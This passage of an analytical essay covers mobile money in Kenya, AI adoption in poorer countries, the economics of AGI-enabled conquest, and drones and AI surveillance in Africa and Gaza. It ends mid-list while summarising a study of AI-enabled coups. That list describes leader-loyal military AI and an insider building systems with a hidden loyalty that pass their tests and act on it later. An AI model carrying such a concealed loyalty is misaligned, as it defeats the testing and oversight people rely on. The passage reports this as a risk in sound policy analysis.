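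Mobile money reached far more Kenyans. In March 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA, which lets people keep money on a basic phone and send it by text message. Agents, many of them shopkeepers, take in and pay out the cash. Within ten years someone in 96 percent of Kenyan households was using it, and the country had 110,000 agents and 2,700 cash machines. Rich countries had nothing comparable at the time, so here a poorer country used a technology more intensively than richer ones did.

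In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack measured the service's effects. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because people who sign up differ from people who do not. Suri and Jack instead counted the mobile money agents within a kilometre of each household. Between 2008 and 2010, the number grew quickly near some homes and hardly at all near others, with no visible connection to how well off the households had been. They then compared the households' living standards in 2014.

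Households headed by women gained most from M-PESA. Those with six new agents nearby consumed 18.5 percent more per person than those with none, and their rate of extreme poverty was about 9 percentage points lower. In the sample, 43 percent of households were extremely poor. Many women had left farming to run small businesses, and relatives could send money quickly after an illness or a bad harvest. Suri and Jack estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households nationwide, 2 percent of the total, out of extreme poverty and moved 185,000 women into business or retail.

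Households headed by men gained much less. They were somewhat less likely to be poor where agents had spread, but their consumption had not grown faster since 2008. Even for households headed by women, the gain is 8.5 percent when measured as growth since 2008 instead of the level in 2014. More than half of all households saw no increase in nearby agents. Suri and Jack dropped Nairobi from the survey after 2011 and lost track of 35 percent of the original households elsewhere, so the national totals are rough.

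The harshest critics, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, contest the findings in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* In *Another False Messiah* they call M-PESA a flawed system that is no answer to poverty and argue that it shows capitalism continuing to "under-develop" Africa. That view is hard to reconcile with the gains for households headed by women, but the number of women entering business does not show how many other people lost trade. A woman who opens a vegetable stall may take customers from the stall next door. Nor do household surveys show how much Safaricom and its shareholders, including the British group Vodafone, earned from the fees.

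### AI so far

AI has spread faster than any of these technologies. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and computers about 20. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half of the traffic, which was still less than their share of the world's population, about three-quarters.

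Intensity of use looks much more like the older pattern. By April 2025, 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, about one thirty-fifth of the share in high-income countries. In upper-middle-income countries the share was 5.8 percent. If about 30 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, as in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly one in 500 of all people in those countries had adopted ChatGPT. These figures are more than a year old, and AI use has grown quickly since. They also leave out other chatbots, so they understate AI use in middle-income countries such as China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT and people use Chinese chatbots.

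The small firms in the World Bank's survey were nearly as likely as American ones to use AI chatbots, but mostly for simple tasks and seldom to change how they operate. The gap is wider for more complex uses, and between small firms and large ones. Developing countries have fewer office jobs that AI can help with, but this explains only part of their lag. A shop that translates a label with a chatbot and a factory that runs its production line with AI both count as adopters of AI, just as a country with a single railway line counts as an adopter of railways.

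The World Bank expects the gains from AI to come slowly where electricity, schooling and local-language data are lacking. M-PESA avoided many such obstacles because it needed only a basic phone and a nearby agent, and AI services that work by voice call or text message could spread in the same way. More demanding uses need reliable electricity, internet access and literacy. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, while almost 90% of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text.

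## Whether AI would make conquest pay

A country that makes little use of new machines may fall behind richer ones, but it usually keeps its land. The LessWrong essay on AGI and war warns that this could change. It replies to the economist Garett Jones, who had suggested that a superintelligent AI might leave humanity alone, since powerful countries today trade with weak ones instead of destroying them. The reply has five premises:

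1. Most of the value that an economy produces today goes to people as pay.
2. People are hard to control, so trade is a cheaper way to benefit from their work than invasion.
3. AGI would drive wages down to the cost of running a machine that does the same job.
4. Land and minerals would stay scarce, and people would live on income from property.
5. An invader could seize that property, kill or expel the inhabitants and run his own machines in their place, and he would lose little trade by doing so.

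The essay gives only part of the explanation for why conquest became rare. In *Fireside Friday* (2023), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that war was the best way for a state to get rich until the Industrial Revolution. Industry then made wars more destructive and raised the return on factories and railways, so a state could do better by producing more and buying what it lacked. If that is right, AGI might make conquest less tempting, because a factory full of robots would earn more than a factory does now, and soldiers or robots guarding a foreign mine could be working at home instead.

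*Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar account of the decline and adds that states living on income from land still have strong economic reasons to want more of it. In an AGI economy, machines would make nearly everything, as in an industrial state, but ore, energy and land would limit growth, as land did in an agrarian kingdom. It is uncertain how scarce ore would be, because AI could also find new deposits and make low-grade ore worth mining, which would hold prices down.

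### An invented copper exporter

The choice that the essay describes comes down to a subtraction:

yearly gain from conquest = resource rent captured − yearly cost of paying for the invasion − cost of occupation − trade lost − cost of retaliation

A country of 20 million people that exported 800,000 tonnes of copper a year would sell it for $8 billion at $10,000 a tonne. If 40 percent of that were resource rent, a conqueror could seize $3.2 billion a year.

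An old rule of thumb calls for 20 occupiers per 1,000 inhabitants, which here means 400,000 posts. The rent works out to $8,000 a year per post, so if each post cost more than that, the occupation alone would use up all the rent.

The rule goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), which argued that an occupier should match its numbers to the population and not to the number of guerrillas, because most of its troops have to protect and control people where they live. Britain used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya in the 1950s and later in Northern Ireland. Quinlivan offered these cases only as a guide to scale, and the range is wide. Goode (2010), in *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency*, cites 2.2 per 1,000 in occupied Germany after 1945, nearly 60 in French Algeria and more than 150 in Chechnya in 2003.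 The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reports that US Army analysts, working from 42 insurgencies, put the minimum at 2.8, with more troops needed as violence rises. The break-even cost changes accordingly:

| Occupiers per 1,000 inhabitants | Example | Posts needed | Break-even cost per post per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Germany after 1945 | 44,000 | $72,700 |
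| 2.8 | US Army analysts' minimum | 56,000 | $57,100 |
| 5.7 | Indian Punjab in the 1990s | 114,000 | $28,100 |
| 20 | Malaya, Northern Ireland | 400,000 | $8,000 |
| 60 | French Algeria | 1,200,000 | $2,700 |
| 150 | Chechnya in 2003 | 3,000,000 | $1,100 |

The German figure comes from a defeated population that offered almost no resistance, so it is a poor guide to occupying a country for its copper. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces relying on coercion need more troops than those trying to win people over. Large numbers do not guarantee success. *The Myth of Force Ratios as core to COIN* (2012) cites one study in which raising the force ratio from 20 to 40 lifted the chance of success from 54 to 83 percent, and another in which raising it from 5 to 80 added less than 15 percentage points.

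The invader must also pay for the invasion. If it costs $30 billion, interest at 5 percent takes $1.5 billion a year, and the break-even falls from $8,000 to $4,250 per post. He could instead have bought a mining concession. If that would have left his company 40 percent of the rent, conquest gains him only the other 60 percent, or $1.92 billion a year, and the break-even is $4,800 per post before the cost of the invasion.

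The finances look better for an invader who takes only the mines, the railway and a port. If a million people live along that corridor, the old rule calls for 20,000 posts, and he can spend $160,000 on each. Expelling those people would further reduce the number of guards he needs, which is why the essay's argument leads to displacement and mass killing. But the expelled people would still live on the other side of the fence, along with the other 19 million.

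### Soldiers and robots

In 2009 the White House estimated that each extra American soldier in Afghanistan would cost about $1 million a year. At that price the invented country's copper would pay for 3,200 soldiers, fewer than one for every 6,000 inhabitants. Local recruits are far cheaper. In 2012 NATO governments planned for an Afghan force of 228,500 soldiers and police at $4.1 billion a year, or about $18,000 each. That is still more than twice the break-even cost for the whole country, but well below the break-even cost for the corridor.

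Human soldiers also need time at home between tours. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army is abroad on six-month tours, each soldier gets only a year between tours. In 1995, keeping ten soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in a country of one million could have tied up about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. The copper exporter has twenty times as many people and, under the old rule, needs 20 soldiers per 1,000, so occupying it would take ten times as many of these battalions as the army had.

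Robots need charging and repair but no home leave, and some are already cheap. In 2024 the Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid robot for $16,000. If it lasted two years, it would cost $8,000 a year, which equals the break-even figure before any spending on weapons, power, repairs or human supervisors. But that robot could not guard a railway, because it is about as tall as a seven-year-old child and runs for roughly two hours on a charge.

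AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks, according to Stanford researchers cited by Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The site also reports a forecast by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on military hardware at Airbus, that most military robots will scout, clear mines and carry supplies instead of fighting. Two Chinese companies each sold more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a tiny number compared with 400,000 posts. Searching a house, questioning a driver at a checkpoint or noticing that a shopkeeper is frightened is much harder for a robot than walking.

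Aircraft are much further along. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes the Valkyrie, an American combat drone that its maker expects to build for $2–5 million each, less than most traditional large drones. It also reports at least 24 models of loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target, then crashes into it. In a demonstration, one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. Drones can watch a railway and kill a saboteur, but they cannot repair the track or control who enters a town.

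As of late 2026, robots do not make the hypothetical occupation affordable. Hardware prices have fallen close to the necessary level, but robots still cannot do an infantryman's job. AGI as the essay defines it could do that job if someone also built enough robot bodies.

### Holding a country that resists

Occupiers have sometimes profited from people as well as land. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied Germany's occupations in the two world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless occupiers could exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing politicians, officials and companies to cooperate. In more developed countries, occupiers had more ways to put pressure on people, and people had more to lose by refusing.

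This weakens the premise that people are too hard to control for conquest to pay. But it does not make the invented country a good target, because a poor country has fewer working institutions for an occupier to take over. Liberman's cases also include occupiers that failed to profit from the conquered economy because they lacked the will or the time.

The record against guerrillas is worse, and machines seem to have contributed. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and found that states routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. They mainly blame mechanisation, because troops in vehicles spend less time among local people, learn less about who is an insurgent, and so reward and punish the wrong people. Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden, using evidence from American and British units that took turns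 in Iraq, argue that how commanders use a force also matters, not only how many vehicles it has.

A garrison of robots would separate the occupier from the villagers even more than armoured vehicles do. But AI could combine camera footage, phone records and drone video to replace some of what infantry used to learn on foot. The garrison would then be much better informed than the armies Lyall and Wilson studied. No army has yet held a hostile country mainly with machines, so their finding is a reason to doubt that robot occupations would work, but it cannot rule them out.

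In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that AGI would help armies less than people expect. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some battles. Armies develop countermeasures to each new weapon, such as the jamming and netting used against drones in Ukraine, and an army must keep replacing what it loses. Even the best route through a well-prepared defence would still bring heavy losses.

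These limits matter most between strong opponents. Weisiger expects the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't to widen, which would put a poor country's regular army at a greater disadvantage. His argument about what follows a victory is more relevant to the copper exporter. He writes that the United States had enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the government it wanted. He adds that AI propaganda would not persuade people to act against their core interests, and that suspicion of it could make them resist harder.

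But the invader in the essay wants copper and doesn't need a friendly government. The two positions disagree mainly about whether an army of machines can extract minerals from a country whose people all hate it. If it can, the failures in Afghanistan and Iraq are weak evidence about the invader's chances. If it can't, the invader has to win consent or remove the inhabitants.

Extraction without consent is vulnerable to sabotage because a copper mine depends on power lines, water and a long railway or pipeline. In the example, the mine's costs are 60 percent of its sales, which leaves a rent of 40 percent. If the costs continue during a stoppage, sabotage that halts exports for 40 percent of the year destroys the entire rent.

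Cheap drones make such sabotage easier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons need only modest computers. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, uses a module capable of 100 trillion operations a second, far below the American export limit they cite, which was 4,800 trillion. Much of the software is free. They expect many armies to have such weapons and think it is futile to try to stop the spread by restricting chips. Ukraine had a far smaller arms budget than Russia when Russia invaded in 2022, but it built nearly five million drones in 2025.

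Ukraine also has engineers, factories and wealthy allies. A poor country would probably have to import its drones or their parts, and China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets that drone motors use. Like Menelik's Ethiopia, such a country would depend on foreign sellers, and it would struggle to defend itself if its only supplier sided with the invader.

### Retaliation

The calculation so far leaves out what other countries would do. Kuwait shows how much that can matter. In 1990 it had about two million inhabitants and sold roughly $10 billion of oil a year, which was very cheap to produce. Under the old rule, Iraq needed 40,000 posts to hold Kuwait and could have spent up to about $250,000 a year on each. Much of Kuwait's wealth was already in the ground, as the essay predicts for every country after AGI. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and an American-led coalition had driven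 it out by the end of February 1991.

The political scientist Emily Meierding thinks such cases show that fighting for oil does not pay. In a 2016 article for Good Authority, she writes that four things reduce the gain. War damages the oil fields, local people attack the occupier, other countries impose sanctions or intervene, and foreign companies are reluctant to invest in occupied fields. She argues that Saddam Hussein attacked Kuwait because he believed the United States was trying to bring down his regime, and that he expected the Americans to try to force him out. Japan and Germany tried to seize oil in the Second World War because their leaders thought they would lose everything without it.

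Robots could reduce some of these costs. An invader with its own AGI would not need foreign engineers, and machines could rebuild a damaged mine. But other states would still react. Meierding notes in Lawfare that seizing another country's oil violates the international law against plunder and threatens to concentrate control of the supply, which gives other powers their own reason to oppose it. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of her book on the subject, she suggests that oil came too late to inspire the imperial adventures that gold and spices had. By 1912, when oil became valuable enough to fight over, nationalism was making people resist foreign rule and a norm against conquest was emerging.

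The norm depends on states being willing to enforce it. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and faced a coalition that no other great power opposed. Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal, still holds much of eastern and southern Ukraine despite years of sanctions. A nuclear-armed state that seized a mining region in a poor country might fare more like Russia than Iraq, especially if its rivals were doing the same elsewhere. Retaliation is therefore the hardest part of the calculation to estimate, and it depends mainly on things other than AI.

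### The political price of war

Leaders also have to justify their soldiers' deaths to their own citizens. In 2010 the United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan, and about 500 of them died. At that rate, an occupier with 400,000 soldiers in the copper country would lose 2,000 a year, and voters would want to know why the copper was worth those deaths. If the occupier sent 400,000 robots instead, its leaders would not have those deaths to justify.

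Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons are the nearest danger, because they do not require AGI. To be conservative, they assume that these weapons will obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They still expect more wars, since a government that risks few of its own soldiers faces less opposition at home when it attacks a weaker country. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and legislators would also find it harder to learn what was happening. A defender unable to kill the invader's soldiers might turn to terrorism or assassination in the invader's own country, so the invader would still lose some people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep soldiers alongside the machines, partly so that governments still risk their own people's lives when they go to war.

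The argument is persuasive about raids and air strikes, where casualties are the main political obstacle. It is weaker for occupations, because robots still cost money, and taxpayers would notice if an occupation cost more than the copper was worth. But a mining company would have no reason to object if it kept the profits while the state paid for the garrison.

A related claim is that people have some power over a ruler who needs large numbers of willing soldiers, because the ruler has to offer them something. Ancient Athens relied on poorer citizens to row its warships, and some historians connect that to their political rights. If machines do the fighting, a ruler no longer needs to bargain or fear mutiny, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that such weapons could threaten representative government.

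Military need has never been enough to produce democracy, though. The Soviet Union had a huge conscript army but no free elections. Democracy can also survive without a draft, as it did in the United States after 1973. Votes, courts and strikes also constrain rulers. But many poor countries have weaker courts and fewer organised workers, so it could matter more there if rulers stopped needing soldiers.

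Conquered people would lose leverage too. Tlaxcala won lasting privileges by helping Cortés, and even the rubber companies in the Congo Free State needed African guards. An occupier with enough robots would not need to reward local allies, but without them it would lose the information and legitimacy they provide.

### Threats instead of wars

An expected profit is not enough to explain a war. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because fighting destroys things, both sides would be better off agreeing to the result in advance. In his example, two parties must divide $100. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each party $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

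More generally, let p be the stronger side's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of war to the stronger and weaker sides, as shares of the prize. If both sides are indifferent to risk, both prefer any deal that gives the stronger side a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂ to war. Such deals always exist because war always costs something.

This means the copper exporter would get peace on worse terms. Suppose a foreign state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it 40 percent of the rent. Fighting is worth 10 percent of the rent to that state, so it will settle for anything above $320 million a year. Now suppose AI weapons raise its chance of winning to 90 percent and cut its cost to 20 percent. Fighting is then worth 70 percent of the rent, so it will not accept less than $2.24 billion a year. The two sides can avoid war in both cases, but in the second, the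 settlement takes most of the poor country's copper income.

Fearon explains that bargaining can fail because states may misjudge each other's strength and have reasons to bluff, and because neither can be sure the other will keep a promise. Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war, because a side gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to demand more later.

AI could worsen both problems. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems, and some of the reasoning carries over to states. AI capabilities are hard to measure and can increase suddenly, so a poor country might refuse a demand because it underestimated the weapons behind it, or might turn to a rival great power before the gap grew. Goldstein also notes that models of this kind stop being useful when one side is overwhelmingly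 stronger, because that side then loses almost nothing by fighting and has little reason to negotiate.

A strong state can threaten a country from the air without occupying it. In Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, the United States carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, with AI helping to identify targets. Such bombing needs no garrison, so the 20-per-1,000 rule does not apply. But aircraft cannot mine copper and bombs may wreck the mine, so the attacker gains the resource only if someone on the ground hands it over.

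Venezuela suggests how that might work. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York. The US government then said it would control the sale of Venezuela's oil, and it dealt with officials from Maduro's own government instead of occupying the country. The United States did not need AGI for this, and few countries could do the same today. Cheaper autonomous weapons could let more of them do it.

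This kind of arrangement lasts only while cooperative rulers stay in office, so the outside power has a reason to protect them from their own people. If it supplied the rulers with surveillance and robot police, the population might be unable to remove them. Subjugating people this way would not require conquest and would cost the outside power far less than 400,000 posts.

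## AI weapons and surveillance already in use in poorer countries

Many developing countries use armed drones and camera networks bought from abroad, but much of this equipment contains little or no AI. A pilot can watch live video and fire a drone's weapons by remote control without AI. Some cheap attack drones also work without it, flying to map coordinates that a soldier entered before launch. Equipment uses AI when its software recognises a truck or a face in the picture, and a drone is an autonomous weapon only if it then attacks without a further human decision.

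### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled eastern Libya, attacked the UN-recognised government in Tripoli. Both sides had foreign drones. EUobserver's *Libya is test of EU geopolitics, ex-UN inspector says* describes Chinese drones that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had smuggled in fighting Turkish ones.

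According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report* (2021), Haftar's aircraft controlled the sky over most of the country at the end of 2019. Turkey then sent Tripoli warships, air defences, signal jammers, military advisers and more drones. Tripoli's forces attacked in March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's away from the city by early June. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down his men as they retreated. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a seven-kilogram quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the panel, soldiers had programmed the weapons to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

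The panel did not say whether the Kargu-2s flew in autonomous or manual mode, or state outright that they had killed anyone, as Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. Newspapers around the world nevertheless reported that a killer robot might have hunted people for the first time. Two specialists disagree in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the drone could work that way but that nobody knew if it had. Long-range rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it is also hard to say which weapon caused which casualties.

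STM denied that the Kargu-2 could attack unless an operator pressed a button, but before the panel's report it had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode and Watts think the company changed its wording but not the drone. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* suggests that the Kargu-2 could probably pick out moving objects on video but could not weigh up targets as a soldier does. Witnesses could not have told whether the drone was attacking autonomously, because an autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as a piloted one.

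Later accounts have stated the claim more firmly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, calls Libya one of the first documented cases of weapons choosing targets by themselves, and gives the wrong year. The panel documented only that Turkey sent Libya a drone that could probably attack on its own. Tripoli's victory did not depend on that ability. Warships, jammers and missiles ended Haftar's control of the air, which left his convoys with little protection from ordinary drones.

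Bode and Watts catalogued 24 self-destroying drones in 2023 and found references to AI for only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. The makers of most of the others said a person approved each strike. Bode and Watts doubt that this approval is always meaningful, because letting sensors pick out targets makes it harder to predict where, when and against whom a drone will strike.

### Drones in Sudan, Ethiopia and the Sahel

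An American drone carried out the first confirmed drone strike in Africa in June 2011, against a militant convoy in Somalia. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* counts at least 900 strikes in 15 African countries since then, with more than 3,000 deaths. Drones killed nearly that many people in Sudan alone in 2025, at least 2,670 including soldiers, according to a count by the conflict monitor ACLED cited in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

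Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group and former ally, since April 2023. The UN Human Rights Office confirmed that the war killed more than 2,230 civilians between January and October 2026, over 1,630 of them by drone, according to a press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The true numbers are probably higher. In the first half of the year, the office documented 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. Both sides are responsible. JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* (2026) reports that drones attributed to the army killed at least 152 civilians in West Kordofan in March. The UN attributed 29 strikes on power and fuel facilities between 20 October and 4 November to the RSF. These strikes caused blackouts that interrupted surgery, dialysis and water supplies far from the front.

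ACLED traces the drone technology of Sudan's army to Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and that of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) to networks linked to the UAE. The UAE denies arming the RSF, although UN experts and others have found evidence that it does. RUSI's *Sudan's civil war, forces, factions and foreign powers* mentions alleged Turkish sales of $120 million to the army. Iranian Mohajer-6 and Ababil drones contributed to army victories, according to *International actors*, a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency. Drones let the RSF hit cities hundreds of kilometres behind the front, which a militia without an air force could not have done ten years earlier. The larger drones on both sides are remotely piloted, and neither the UN nor ACLED counts attacks by autonomous weapons separately.

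In Ethiopia, the government gained the most from drones. Rebels from the northern region of Tigray had come within about 200 kilometres of the capital by November 2021. The government attacked their long supply lines with Turkish, Chinese and Iranian drones, and the rebels retreated north within weeks. In January 2022, a drone strike killed more than 50 people in a camp for displaced families at Dedebit. The army has since used drones against militias in the Amhara region.

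Morning Star's *Increase in civilian deaths in drone strikes across Africa* describes research by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, into large armed drones from Turkey, China and Iran. The group counted at least 943 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Africa in the three years to November 2024, about half in Ethiopia. It probably missed some deaths, because it relied on published reports of strikes and much of Ethiopia's Tigray region had no telephone or internet service during the war there.

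Mali and Burkina Faso, in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, bought Turkish drones to fight jihadists and separatists. In November 2023 drones helped Mali's army and Russian mercenaries retake the northern town of Kidal. The governments' advantage shrank as their opponents began to arm small commercial drones. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. Groups based in Mali carried out more than half of them. From September 2025, jihadists blockaded fuel deliveries to Mali's capital, and the army could not keep the roads open even with its drones.

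allAfrica's *West Africa* lists the main sellers of drones to African countries in 2025 as Turkey with 32, China with 27, Israel with 18 and the United States with 14. Nigeria, Algeria and Ethiopia bought the most. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the army is the side gaining from the air. ACLED's *Africa Overview* (2026) recorded more air and drone strikes there in February 2026 than in any earlier month. One of them killed the military spokesman of M23, the rebel movement that holds much of the east.

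Drones have helped both governments and their opponents, depending on who had a foreign supplier and how soon the enemy found one too. This resembles the rifle trade before Adwa more than the one-sided firepower at Omdurman. But the weapons mostly let armies and militias fight each other for longer, and drones also hit civilians in markets and camps.

### From camera to arrest

Surveillance uses AI more than these wars do, because its main problem is sorting through the data it collects. A city with thousands of cameras produces more video than its police can watch.

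A facial-recognition system finds a face in a picture and converts it into a long list of numbers. The software has learned from millions of photographs to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. It compares the list with those of people the police are looking for and alerts an officer if the similarity is above a set threshold. Other software reads number plates. Phone companies record which mast each phone connects to and when. Where the law requires people to show identity documents to buy a SIM card, the police can match those movements to names. Software can combine all these records to show who was near a protest and where they slept that night.

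Even an accurate facial recognition system gives many false alarms when few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose cameras scan 200,000 faces a day, 20 of them belonging to wanted people. The system recognises 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 others. The police get 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so about 92 percent of the alerts point to the wrong person. A careful force would check identities before arresting anyone, but one that wants to frighten protesters may not mind the errors.

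At every stage, someone also has to act on the result. A ruler needs officers who will make arrests, and if courts release the people arrested, he also needs compliant judges. AI mostly reduces the number of people he needs for watching and searching.

### Huawei in Uganda and Zambia

In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, had helped two African governments spy on opponents. In Uganda, intelligence officers had failed to get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become the leading challenger to President Yoweri Museveni. They asked Huawei engineers for help, and the engineers used spyware to get into his WhatsApp group. The police then stopped rallies he had planned and arrested him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, Huawei employees helped the authorities get into the phones and Facebook pages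 of bloggers who had criticised President Edgar Lungu, and locate the bloggers so that the police could arrest them.

Huawei denied hacking anyone. The newspaper found no sign that the Chinese government had spied through these projects or that Huawei's executives in China had approved the work. It also found nothing special about Huawei's equipment that made the spying possible. But a spokesman for Zambia's ruling party told the newspaper that the country's telecoms regulator worked with Huawei to trace people who spread "fake news".

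Little of this was AI. Spyware copies messages from a phone, and installing it doesn't require facial recognition. Uganda's police did use AI the following year. They had bought a Huawei camera network for about $126 million. After protests in November 2020 over another arrest of Wine, Quartz reported that the police were using the network's facial recognition and number-plate readers to find participants. They arrested more than 800 people, but nobody has published how many the cameras identified.

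Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986, for most of that time without AI. Lungu had help from the same supplier but lost Zambia's presidential election in August 2021 by almost a million votes. The country still had an electoral commission that counted the votes and an army that accepted the result.

Huawei's sales are part of a larger market. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI surveillance of some kind. Huawei had supplied at least 50 countries, and American firms had supplied 32. In 2023 Tony Roberts and colleagues at the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, put African governments' spending on surveillance technology at more than $1 billion a year. Nigeria was the largest buyer, with known contracts of about $2.7 billion over a decade. The sellers came from China, Israel, Europe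 and the United States. The $1 billion total covers phone interception and spyware as well as cameras, so it doesn't measure how much of the surveillance uses AI.

### Whether facial recognition strengthens autocrats

For their 2023 paper *AI-tocracy*, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched local police contracts for facial recognition in China with news reports of unrest. After unrest in an area, its police bought more of the technology.

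The paper "AI-tocracy" uses the weather to test whether police facial recognition reduces protests in China. Comparing places with many and few cameras would be misleading, because police buy more cameras where they expect trouble. But people protest more on fine days, and the weather doesn't influence camera purchases. Good weather led to fewer additional protests in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies with police contracts also went on to develop more software, including for private customers, and were more likely to export.

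That is good evidence that the technology suppresses protest in China, where the police are numerous, well funded and experienced at controlling protests, but weaker evidence about Uganda. Fewer protests may also mean that people complain in other ways, and Beraja and his co-authors could only observe reported unrest.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 paper by the same economists, counted about 200 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese firms and about 130 by American firms. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. This pattern did not appear for AI from the United States or for other advanced technology from China. Elections, courts and other institutions in the buying countries tended to deteriorate around the time of the purchases. The sales data cannot show whether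 the cameras help to weaken democracy or whether rulers who have already decided on a crackdown buy cameras for it.

### Foreign control and repression at home

Most of the cases so far do not amount to subjugation by outsiders. Ugandan police arrested Ugandans for the benefit of the country's own president, Ethiopia's government chose its own targets, and Sudan's generals are fighting over who will rule Sudan. Foreigners do not govern these countries, but they sold the tools and often profited, which makes them complicit in what followed.

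In Libya, a drone killed 26 cadets at a military school in Tripoli in January 2020. A BBC investigation concluded that the UAE controlled the drone, which the UAE denies. Turkey saved the Tripoli government and in return got a maritime agreement that supports its claims in the eastern Mediterranean, signed on the same day as their military agreement. A new government replaced that one in March 2021 after UN-led talks, so Turkey gained influence but not a permanent client.

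Suppliers also have power over the fighters they equip. According to an AFP explainer that allAfrica published in March 2026, deliveries through Chad picked up after Egypt disrupted the RSF's supply route through Libya. The UAE has invested billions of dollars in the Horn of Africa and gained access to farmland, gold and the Red Sea. If it stopped the flow of weapons to the RSF, the group would have to find another backer or fight with much less. This dependence could become subjugation if one side won and could rule only with its supplier's help.

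The strongest evidence of outsiders using AI to control a population comes from the Palestinian territories, which the World Bank counts as a developing economy. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a program called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an air strike, although they knew that roughly one in ten was wrong. The Israeli army says that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that the program is a database that analysts consult. Amnesty International has documented Israeli checkpoints in the West Bank that use facial recognition to decide whether Palestinians may pass. AI has made Israel's control more thorough, but Israel had controlled these territories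 for more than fifty years before it had such software, and it holds them with a large conscript army.

### Coups with AI

The writers who worry about AI-enabled coups have something further off in mind. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long study from a research group that works on advanced AI, starts, like the argument about robot soldiers, from a ruler's need for people who can refuse orders. Forethought names three ways in which AI could remove this check:

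1. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. For example, a president might insist during a crisis that new military robots follow his orders, and nobody might settle what they do when his orders are illegal.
2. Somebody inside an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty. They would pass their tests and act on it only later, perhaps after an army had installed them.
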